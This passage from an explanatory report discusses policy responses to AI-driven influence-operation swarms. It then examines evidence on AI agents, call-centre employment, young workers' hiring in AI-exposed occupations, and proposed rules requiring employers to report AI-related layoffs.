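Schroeder and colleagues' main technical proposal is that platforms continuously watch for accounts whose behaviour is too coordinated to be a coincidence, with outside audits of the results. Platforms would not have to rule on what is true, only on which accounts are acting together. This would work well against the operations known today. The French sites shared one hosting setup and the same timing, and accounts in the operation linked to the UAE posted near-identical graphics on the same day.

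Swarms would be harder to detect because varied behaviour is part of what defines them. Real people also coordinate, and a detector that flags supporters of a strike because they all started posting within an hour would silence genuine public opinion.

Even a good detector would wrongly flag many real users. Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to swarms, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes while wrongly flagging 1% of real users. It would flag 9,000 fakes and almost 100,000 real people, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts would be genuine. This is a good reason to prefer mild responses, at least until someone has checked the flagged accounts. One proposal is optional "AI shields" that label suspicious posts or let users hide them. A swarm could abuse any shared reporting system by reporting its opponents.

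They also consider defensive agents that would answer a proven campaign with clearly labelled counter-messages. They call this perhaps the most perilous option, because a government could use it against its critics. It would also add machine-written posts to a conversation that already has too many.

### Proof that an account is human, and its cost to anonymity

Another approach is to make fake people harder to create. Schroeder and colleagues want stronger evidence of where accounts come from, including ways for people to prove they are human and still post anonymously.

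In one common design, an issuer such as a public office checks once that an applicant is a real person who has not applied before, then gives them a digital credential. When they join a platform, cryptography lets them prove that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. The platform also receives a code that stays the same for that person on that site, so it can refuse them a second account. The code differs between sites, so two platforms can't compare their records to track someone.

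If proof of personhood had limited each person to one account, the Turkish company would have needed about 1,000 credentials for its fake accounts. But a human could obtain a credential and still let an AI write the posts. Poor people might rent out their credentials for a few dollars. The dating-app studio already paid real people to appear where its AI could not, and the Russian research centre had real employees. Proof of personhood would make a swarm more expensive, but an operator with a government's budget could probably still afford one.

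The threat to anonymity is serious even if the cryptography works. The issuer knows who applied, and in many countries it would be the government that dissidents are hiding from. That government could refuse them credentials or treat an application as suspicious. Millions of people also have no identity documents. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge both problems, along with the privacy risks of using fingerprints or iris scans instead. If platforms then give less prominence to accounts without credentials, people with good reasons to stay unidentified will lose much of their audience even if no one bans them.

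The exiled Iranian movement's operators collected data from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. If a list linking such people's accounts to their names leaked, they could be imprisoned. It seems wise to keep credentials voluntary, to have several independent issuers, and to use proof of personhood mainly where the number of people matters, for example in online petitions and polls. A whistleblower's post should be judged by its evidence, without requiring proof that the author has only one account.

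### An observatory, and less money for fake engagement

Schroeder and colleagues also propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies that would agree on standards of evidence and publish verified reports of incidents. It would have no power to punish anyone, though regulators could act on its findings.

Informal cooperation of this kind already works. Anthropic found the Central African operation after a tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group, and the Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI. An observatory could make such exchanges routine and give independent researchers access to data that companies now release only when they choose. By contrast, official cooperation has weakened. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the American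 federal government was working less closely with states and companies before the midterms. An observatory outside government would be less exposed to such changes, but it would still depend on platforms for most of its evidence. Platforms have little reason to volunteer that evidence, because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures they sell to advertisers.

That is partly why the paper targets financial incentives. It proposes that platforms pay nothing for content that swarms have spread, ignore artificial engagement when ranking posts, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. Uncooperative platforms would be removed from advertising markets or app stores, a drastic penalty that a government could easily turn against a platform it disliked.

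Cutting off advertising revenue would have done little in the main commercial cases, because the French and Turkish firms seem to have earned their money from clients. Auditing view counts looks more promising, because clients who could see that the views were artificial might stop paying for them. The Turkish company's software displayed view counts in the millions, which Anthropic couldn't verify, and had a setting for how many artificial views each client's posts should receive. Governments that run their own operations would be harder to discourage, since they don't need to make a profit.

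## Call centres and remote work as agents take over tasks

Call centres are a good place to start looking for jobs lost to AI agents, because they receive millions of short, similar requests, many of which agents can already handle.

### How automation removes and creates work

Economists often begin with the model in Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), which treats production as a range of tasks, each done by either people or machines. When a machine takes over a task, employers need fewer people for it, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call displacement. But automation can also make the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it and people get more work on the tasks that machines can't do. New tasks, such as website design, which nobody did for a living in 1980, also raise the demand for labour if people are better at them than machines are.

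These gains may not match the losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry especially about "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace a worker but save little money. Such technologies displace as many people as a far more productive machine would, but barely lower prices for customers.

Suppose a call centre employs 100 people, who each answer 100 calls a week. It then installs an AI agent that resolves 40% of calls without human help. All the numbers in this example are invented.

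| What happens to demand | Calls a week | Calls left for people | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Calls stay the same | 10,000 | 6,000 | 60 |
| Calls rise by 20% | 12,000 | 7,200 | 72 |
| Calls rise by 67% | 16,667 | 10,000 | 100 |

Call volume is unlikely to rise by 67%. If a call costs $5 when a person answers it and $1 when the AI agent does, having the agent answer 40% of calls lowers the average cost from $5 to $3.40. To keep all 100 people employed, clients would then have to spend about $56,700 a week on calls, up from $50,000. Total spending does rise after a price drop for some products, but few people will call their bank more often because the bank's costs have dropped. Extra calls are more likely to come from companies that offered only email support until a phone line became affordable.

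The table probably also exaggerates the job losses because agents tend to settle the easy calls. If those take three minutes each and the rest take eight, for an average of six, an agent that handles 40% of the calls removes only 20% of the work. The centre would then need 80 people for the same 10,000 calls, and a 25% rise in calls would restore all the jobs.

AI can also help the people who answer calls. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a column by the economist JC Punongbayan, cites a study in which AI assistance let customer support workers resolve 15% more issues an hour, with the largest gains for less experienced staff. If the number of calls stays the same, a centre whose workers are 15% faster needs 13% fewer workers, although employers often present this kind of help as the safe alternative to replacement.

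### What tests of agents on paid work measure

Soni and colleagues tested OpenHands-Versa in TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company where agents do office tasks that involve shared files, project-tracking software and chats with simulated co-workers. Each task has several checkpoints, and in June 2025 OpenHands-Versa passed all of them on 33.14% of the tasks. The test also has a more generous score that gives credit for partly completed tasks.

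GDPval, a test that OpenAI introduced in autumn 2025, covers 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model did at least as well as the professional on just under half of the tasks. By December 2025, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.2 did so on about 71%.

Agents did far worse at about the same time on the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tested them on 240 complete freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations, games and data analysis. The projects had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours, at a median price of $200. An agent received the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%). These were mostly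 small jobs, since they made up only 1.2% of the projects' total value.

Many of the failures were basic. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues say the two tests' results differ because GDPval covers tasks common to many professions, such as writing and web search, while their own index requires agents to complete whole projects.

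By July 2026, the best score on the index had risen to 16.1%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Claude Fable 5 achieved this score, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. American export controls interrupted Fable 5's run after 218 of the 240 projects. Even if it had failed the remaining 22, its score would have been 14.6%.

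Part of the improvement came from the scaffold, which now included a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, so the scores may overstate its lead. Still, all three models beat every earlier score, and stronger models have come out since.

The research group Epoch AI tested agents on its own work, giving six models 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November the group tested the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are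 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Eleven tasks from one unusual employer can't represent office work in general, but they show that models which prove hard theorems can still fall short at everyday work.

### Why a score is not a share of jobs lost

The index leaves out too much work to show that agents can now replace 16% of freelancers. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, because such projects are hard to turn into a standard test. A call-centre worker talks to customers all day, so the index provides almost no evidence about that job. Many other jobs combine computer work with tasks that no such test includes. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the management professor Ethan Mollick similarly points out that using a computer is just one task among many in most jobs.

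Agents may also cost more than people, because a client can't know in advance which one project in six will succeed. If every attempt used Fable 5's full $150 budget, each acceptable result would cost about $930, compared with an average human price of $633. Actual spending may have been much lower, and clients would soon learn which projects to give to an agent. But somebody still has to check the work, and AI apparently can't do that reliably yet. Automated graders tested for the index gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the score that human evaluators did.

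Freelancers can also lose work to an agent that scores low on the index. An agent that fails to finish any project might still do half of each one, and a client could then pay a freelancer for five hours instead of ten. The agent would score zero, but freelancers would lose half their income unless the lower prices attracted more clients.

Some evidence suggests that new kinds of work are appearing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. This fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's account of new tasks, but it doesn't show that freelancers have more work overall. Both companies also stand to gain from good news about AI and freelancing.

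Mazeika and colleagues argue that this account may not hold for AI with general abilities. People whose calculating jobs went to electronic calculators could retrain for work that calculators couldn't do, but a general AI might be able to do the new work too. If agents learn new tasks as quickly as people do, new tasks will no longer protect workers from displacement, even if they did after earlier waves of automation. A best score of 16.1% suggests that agents have not reached that point, but a sixfold rise in under a year makes the possibility hard to dismiss.

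### Call-centre employment around the world

Global call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without a year-on-year fall, and the latest drop was the steepest.

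The best evidence that AI contributed is that call-centre employment in middle-income countries tracked other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and has since stalled or shrunk while those jobs have kept growing. A general economic slowdown would presumably have affected both. The cause could still be something else specific to customer service, such as a correction after overhiring during the pandemic, or better websites that give customers fewer reasons to call.

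The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell by 106,000, or 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). The magazine also estimates that between 30% and 45% of American call-centre staff leave every year. A centre with 100 workers could therefore cut four jobs without dismissing anyone, by not replacing four of the people who quit. A slow decline mostly hurts people who would otherwise have been hired, which is one reason economists pay close attention to young workers.

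The Philippines, one of the world's main suppliers of call-centre work, seems to be an exception to the global trend. The Straits Times reports that its contact centres and related business services added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025 and now employ 1.68 million. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) gives the same total from an industry association, which credits AI with helping the sector grow. The association is not a neutral judge of AI's effect, and its total includes office services as well as calls.

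Both trends can be real. Revelio Labs found that the decline began in high-income countries, and some of the work that left them may have gone to Manila. If an agent handles the simple calls, a company may find it worthwhile to send the rest to a cheaper country. AI may also make offshoring easier. An early AI translation feature on eBay raised international exports by 17.5%, according to Fortune (2026), and the economist Emma Harrington suggests that something similar may now be happening with labour. If so, some of the American decline would reflect jobs moving abroad, and the Philippine growth would be weak evidence of global demand for call-centre workers.

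The wider Philippine outsourcing industry is still growing, but more slowly than before. Its workforce nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, according to Fortune, which works out at about 7% or 8% a year. In 2025 it grew by 3.7%. The industry has also cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. Punongbayan thinks the lower target partly corrects excessive optimism, and points out that proposed American restrictions on offshore call centres could also make clients hesitate. He adds that a growing total can conceal displacement, because hiring might have been stronger without automation, although that difference cannot be observed.

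People who leave call centres in middle-income countries seldom move up. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8% of those who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less money. Call-centre staff often change jobs anyway, so many of these people probably left by choice. People pushed out by automation could well do worse, particularly if they all look for similar jobs at the same time.

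Revelio Labs reports that TP, one of the largest call-centre companies, wants to save €150–170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. It also reports that the head of TaskUs, a competitor, has said agents could reduce the cost of customer support by 25–50%. These figures are targets and estimates, and executives have good reason to sound confident about AI in front of investors.

### Klarna's assistant

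Klarna, a Swedish payments company, became the best-known case of replacing service staff with AI. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna said this equalled the work of 700 full-time staff.

Spread over 700 people, 2.3 million conversations a month is about 150 per person per working day, or one every three minutes or so, but Klarna said that customers had previously needed 11 minutes to resolve a problem. People can handle several chats at once, which may explain some of the gap, but many of the assistant's conversations were probably very simple. If so, two thirds of the chats would have been much less than two thirds of the work, as with the easy calls in the invented call centre.

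In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that the quality of service had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It also kept the assistant, which it said in November 2025 was doing the work of 853 people. Many commentators treated the recruitment as proof that the experiment had failed, but Klarna seems to have discovered only that it had automated some of the wrong conversations.

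Nobody outside the companies involved can say how many people lost their jobs. Klarna bought most of its customer service from large contractors, which could move workers to other clients when Klarna needed fewer of them, so some may have kept their jobs. But if many clients automate at once, the contractors will run out of places to move people.

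## Payroll records of young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Some employers, including many call centres, can shrink by not replacing people who leave. The young people they would otherwise have hired are hard to count because they never appear in company records. Economists can still check whether young people's employment has grown more slowly in occupations where AI could do much of the work.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studies young workers in jobs exposed to AI, using records from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The Stanford economists first published the paper in August 2025, and the August 2026 edition extends the data to June 2026. The title refers to the canaries that miners once took underground to warn them of bad air. The economists think young workers may provide a similar early warning.

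### How the economists rank occupations

The economists' main sample consists of firms that ADP could follow every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. Job titles are missing for about 30% of these employees, and where they could, the economists took the title from the same person's other records.

The researchers ranked occupations by AI exposure using GPT-4's estimates of how far a language model could automate each task in O*NET, a standard American catalogue of what each occupation involves. They combined the estimates by occupation and sorted the occupations into fifths. Software developers are in the most exposed fifth, and bookkeeping clerks and receptionists also rank fairly high. The least exposed fifth includes cleaners and manual labourers.

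These ratings estimate what AI could do, whether or not employers use it. The economists' second measure was the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies what people ask Claude to do. It separates automation, where Claude does a task in place of a person, from complementary use, where Claude helps a person do it.

### The six facts

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job displacement. Employment in their sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it grew by about 4%.

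Second, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three fifths. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Third, the gap for young workers has widened from 15% in July 2025.

Fourth, the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs. Young people already in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often, and departures fell in both exposed and less exposed occupations.

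The fifth fact is the economists' best evidence that AI is involved. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks, and held steady or rose where they mostly use it as a helper. An occupation one standard deviation higher on automation had about 10% weaker employment growth among 22–25-year-olds, and the effect shrank steadily with age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate offers, but complements the practical knowledge that comes with experience. But the link between textbook knowledge and weaker hiring disappears when they account for how many graduates each occupation employs.

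Base pay has barely diverged. The records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in highly paid, exposed jobs, so they may not show some changes in pay.

### Working out the 19%

The 19% is not a fall in employment. In November 2022, about 57% of the 22–25-year-olds in the sample worked in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. For every 1,000 of them, the changes since then are as follows.

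| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 570 | 507 | −11% |
| Other three fifths | 430 | 473 | +10% |
| All occupations | 1,000 | 980 | −2% |
| Two most exposed fifths, if they had kept pace | 570 | 627 | +10% |

If the exposed occupations had also grown by 10%, they would employ 627 young people instead of 507. The shortfall of 120 jobs is 19% of 627. Of those 120 jobs, 63 existed in November 2022 and have since disappeared, and the other 57 are jobs that 10% growth would have added.

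The calculation also assumes that the less exposed occupations were unaffected. If a graduate who can't find office work takes a warehouse job instead, the count for exposed jobs falls and the count for the comparison group rises, and both changes widen the gap. The economists found little change in how often workers switch between more and less exposed jobs, but that check can't include people who never got an exposed job.

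Earlier editions gave smaller headline figures, 13% in August 2025 and then 16%. In the November edition, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) described the 16% as a relative decline "controlling for firm-level shocks", meaning that their regression compared changes in exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm. If a struggling firm cut all its young staff equally, the cut would not affect the 16% figure, but it is included in the 19%. Comparing 13%, 16% and 19% therefore exaggerates how fast the gap has grown, since the like-for-like change is from 15% to 19%.

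The economists say they switched to a simpler measure because it needs no modelling choices. That is a fair reason, but the older method has also become less favourable to their argument. With the sample rules of August 2025, the estimated decline inside firms for the most exposed fifth was about 11%. With the same rules and the current data, it is about 5%, which could easily be due to chance. The estimate for the next fifth is still about 12%. They report all this in an appendix and attribute the differences to improvements in their data processing, but the abstract lists three other weaknesses and not this one. The omission matters because the older method is the better one for ruling out problems at particular firms as the cause of the decline.

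### Interest rates, remote work and education

To test other explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using firms whose records go back to 2018. They then adjusted for other differences between occupations.

| Adjustment | Gap for ages 22–25, in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
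| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing makes firms hire less. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changes almost nothing, because the most sensitive occupations, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates stabilised and then fell. The economists acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect on office jobs.

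Remote work could make firms reluctant to hire beginners, who are harder to train from a distance. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappears once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could on ADP's records and found that the link with AI exposure held while the link with remote work weakened. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, so the difference in data may explain the disagreement. Among jobs that people can't do from home, young people's employment also grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI, which is hard to explain by remote work.

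Education is the most serious rival explanation for the gap. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap. In the sample that starts in 2021, the adjustment cuts it from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 could be due to chance. Perhaps the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared, or demand for graduates weakened for some other reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may affect graduates more because language models are good at what universities teach. In that case, adjusting for education would remove part of the effect they are trying to measure.

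This is hard to settle with their data, because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth. They also find the gap among occupations with few graduates, so poor preparation at university can't be the whole explanation. Their plausible range of 9 to 18 points seems reasonable, though chance alone could put the true figure outside it.

### A decline that began before ChatGPT

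By mid-2020, early in the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations. It has since fallen about 30 points on the same measure, which erased the pandemic gain and left it about 17 points below its earlier level.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the boom had fully unwound by November 2022. A mere return to normal should have ended there, but the decline continued for more than three years. This is a good argument against a simple pandemic explanation. However, the decline was no faster after ChatGPT's release than before it. It was 13 points in the little under two and a half years before the release and 17 points in the just over three and a half years after, or about five points a year in both periods. Something other than AI may therefore have contributed throughout.

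A general shortage of vacancies could explain part of the gap. American firms have been hiring and dismissing few people, which mostly hurts those who don't yet have a job. The economists reply that the gap also appears among 18–21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where exposed and less exposed occupations differ less in how much they depend on new entrants. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations also makes little difference, so a correction after overhiring in technology can't explain most of the gap.

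Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in ADP's records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, with gaps of more than 20 points in both. They disagree about education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. ADP's sample also contains too many large firms and exposed jobs to represent the country. The fall in hiring for young office workers is probably real, but the 19% figure can't be assumed to hold for all young Americans.

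Other work points the same way. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites studies that found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in both the United States and Britain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the sharpest decline in the American states that use Claude most, about 19% for the most exposed fifth. But they describe all their results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused them.

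### Firms that pay for AI

Two accountants get the same exposure ranking even if only one works at a firm that uses AI. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) instead used firms' spending to identify which ones had adopted AI. They combined payments handled by Ramp, a company that processes business spending, with Revelio Labs' headcounts, which come from online professional profiles. Their sample has 21,559 American firms. They count a firm as an adopter once it has spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row.

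The 1,664 heaviest spenders initially spent an average of $34 per employee a month on AI, and the other adopters less than $3. Over the two years after adoption, the heavy spenders had 10% more staff and 12% more entry-level staff than similar firms that adopted later. The lighter spenders showed no significant difference. Fortune's *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (2026) reports that the lighter spenders had "no headcount growth at all", but the comparison shows only that they grew no faster than firms that had not yet adopted AI.

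The heavy spenders are small firms, with about 27 employees on average, ten of them at entry level. A 12% increase in entry-level staff is about one extra person per firm, or roughly 2,000 across the group, which is far too few to offset a national decline.

Firms that choose AI also differ from firms that don't. In the year before adopting, the typical heavy spender had grown by 8.9%, compared with 1.6% for a typical firm that never adopted. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compare adopters only with later adopters in the same spending group. This is a clear improvement, but firms don't adopt at random times. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and recruit staff in the same month, and the effect of the money would then look like an effect of AI. In three of the 11 earlier months they checked, the difference in headcount between the heavy spenders and the comparison group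 was already statistically significant.

The size of the later estimates is another reason for doubt. Eighteen months after adoption, heavy spenders had about 32% more staff than the comparison group. Software that initially cost a 27-person firm about $900 a month seems unlikely to have caused most of that difference. The gains are also statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software and media companies.

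Kharazian and colleagues show that firms can use AI heavily and still hire junior workers. They conclude that their results count against predictions of broad job loss, but the results are limited evidence about total employment. If an adopter wins customers from a rival, the rival may cut jobs, and those cuts won't appear in the adopter's headcount. The economists also advise young people to prefer employers that use AI. This may be sensible even if AI didn't cause those firms to grow, because a growing firm is a good place to start a career.

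### Two Danish studies

Denmark has unusually good records, because its statistics office can link surveys about AI to people's pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, used a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and accounting. By December 2024, workers who used chatbots had seen no measurable change in earnings or hours compared with similar workers who did not. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%.

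Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young people's employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark, as in the United States. But it declined just as much at workplaces that did not encourage chatbots. This is probably the best evidence against AI as the cause of the early decline, because if chatbots were replacing young workers, employment should fall first where employers encourage their use. The comparison is imperfect, since about 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer did not encourage it. Firms might also have hired less because they expected AI to improve.

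A newer study points the other way. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a September paper from Denmark's central bank, followed firms that first reported using AI in 2023. The researchers estimated each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022, then measured how far employment later departed from it. Compared with firms that did not use AI, employment at adopters was about 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025.

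The whole shortfall came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which were about 15% below their path. They hired fewer people rather than dismissing more. Among adopters of all sizes, employment in exposed occupations was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations, and the drop was sharper for young graduates. Wages did not change.

The later end date explains only part of the disagreement, because the bank's researchers already saw a shortfall at about the time Humlum and Vestergaard's data end. The studies also define adoption differently. One relies on workers' reports of whether their employer encouraged chatbots, and the other on firms' own reports of using any kind of AI. Bonin and colleagues' method also has a weakness, because it projects a trend from only two years. Firms that grew unusually fast in 2021 and 2022 would probably have slowed down anyway, and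 if those firms were more likely to adopt AI, then AI did not cause all of the shortfall.

Small firms that adopted AI therefore grew faster than expected in the American study and slower than expected in the Danish one. Both results could be correct, because adoption can affect hiring in two ways, which Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) separate in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* A firm that becomes more productive may need more workers of every kind, but AI also takes over some tasks and reduces the need for certain kinds of worker. The first effect might be larger in a young software company with many potential customers, and the second in an established small firm with steady demand. But the difference could also come from which firms adopted AI, and Bonin and colleagues do not claim to have measured a causal effect.

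Bonin and colleagues also found no visible effect on total Danish employment. Signe Krogstrup, one of the central bank's governors, takes this to mean that people who might have joined the firms using AI found work elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026).

### Unemployment, productivity and labour's share

The American figures for late 2026 don't look like mass displacement. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment fell to 4.0% that month, even though the economy lost 6,000 jobs. Analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment could still fall because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 in November, and by a million over the past year.

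Carl Weinberg, an economist Rainey quotes, called the report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants work has it. But wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, and employers short of workers would normally have to offer more. The largest loss Rainey lists was 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality, where language models are not an obvious cause.

A problem confined to young office workers could easily go unnoticed in national figures. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, so even if all 120 missing jobs per 1,000 young workers had disappeared from the economy, total employment would be only about 1% lower. Unemployment figures also do not count graduates who stay at university or stop looking for work.

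If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be rising quickly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that it grew at an annual rate of 1.4% in the second quarter, while hours worked rose slightly. In the first quarter, output per hour was 2.8% higher than a year earlier, above the average of 2.1% since 1947 (Quartz, 2026). Growth of this size is compatible with some help from AI, but it does not suggest that AI is suddenly doing a large part of people's work.

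Labour's share of income, the part of output that workers receive as pay, looks more worrying. It was 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Automation can lower this share because more of the income goes to the machines' owners. But the share was falling long before language models existed, and it also falls when prices rise faster than wages.

### Chatbots or agents

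Very little of this evidence concerns agents specifically. The exposure ratings cover language models in general, and Humlum and Vestergaard studied chatbots. Bonin and colleagues found that firms mostly used AI to generate text and code, which might or might not involve an agent.

The timing suggests that agents did not cause most of the gap in the ADP records. The gap had already reached 15% by July 2025, when one of the best published agents could complete only about a third of the tasks in a simulated company. Agents improved greatly over the following year, but the gap grew by about four points, slightly less than its earlier average of five to six points a year. So there is no sign that agents have accelerated the decline. However, firms may need more than a year to reorganise around agents, and the records end before the models of autumn 2026 came out.

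The split between automation and complementary use comes closer to measuring the use of agents, because people hand whole tasks to agents. But pasting a letter into a chatbot and asking for a translation may also count as automation. Newer releases of the index include requests that other software sends to Claude, which probably capture more agents. With those requests included, the link between automation and weaker employment of young people is about as strong as before.

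Kharazian and colleagues have the most direct information on agent use. They measured AI spending per employee partly because high spenders tend to buy coding agents and direct access to models, while low spenders mostly buy chat subscriptions. So the firms that hired more juniors were also the most likely to use agents, but they were already growing fastest.

A better test would compare similar firms before and after they started using agents, and track the jobs whose tasks the agents took over. Researchers can't currently run this test with ADP's records because the firms in them are anonymous, so there is no way to tell what each one bought. Ramp's payment records might work, since they often show the product as well as the seller.

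## Proposals to protect workers from displacement

Payroll records can show that a company hired fewer young people, but not why. Some American lawmakers want employers to report the reason. Others want to support or retrain people who lose work to AI, often with money from AI companies. By early December 2026, three states had adopted some form of disclosure rule, while the federal proposals were still bills.

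### Asking employers about AI

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. The bill would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI's effects on jobs to the Department of Labor every quarter, and the department would publish the results, according to a press release from Warner (2025). MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting* adds that the reports would cover layoffs, hiring, retraining and positions left unfilled because of AI. The draft counted people laid off "largely due to AI", according to CIO Dive. Three House members introduced their own version in June 2026. Warner has since proposed a voluntary scheme, which is listed in the American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*.

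New York has the first results from asking employers to report layoffs linked to automation. Since March 2025, its labour department has asked employers who file a mass-layoff notice to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and to name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year and none ticked it, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). They included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had all discussed adopting AI tools, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026).

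If every employer had answered accurately, zero out of 160 would suggest that AI contributed to layoffs at no more than about 2% of such companies. That is hard to reconcile with figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced job cuts. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 American job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the total, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). The two counts cover different places and periods, and a few very large cuts could account for much of the 21%. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that employers answer differently depending on who asks.

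New York added the question without changing the law behind the notices, so employers may not know whether they have to answer or whether AI must be the only cause. Ticking the box could also bring bad publicity. But companies have an incentive to blame AI when they speak to investors, because it sounds better than falling sales or past overhiring. A company might also dismiss people to free up money for AI before the software can do any of their work.

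Even an honest employer may not know how many job losses AI caused. Suppose a call centre with 100 staff loses 10% of its calls to a rival in the same year that an agent takes over 40% of the calls. The centre now needs 54 people. It would have needed 90 without the agent, so the agent eliminated 36 jobs by that count. But if the rival had taken no calls, the agent would have cut the staff from 100 to 60, eliminating 40 jobs. Both counts are defensible, and neither shows which of the 46 people lost their jobs to AI. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* names reliable attribution as a key open question about the six bills on AI and work introduced in the year to mid-March 2026.

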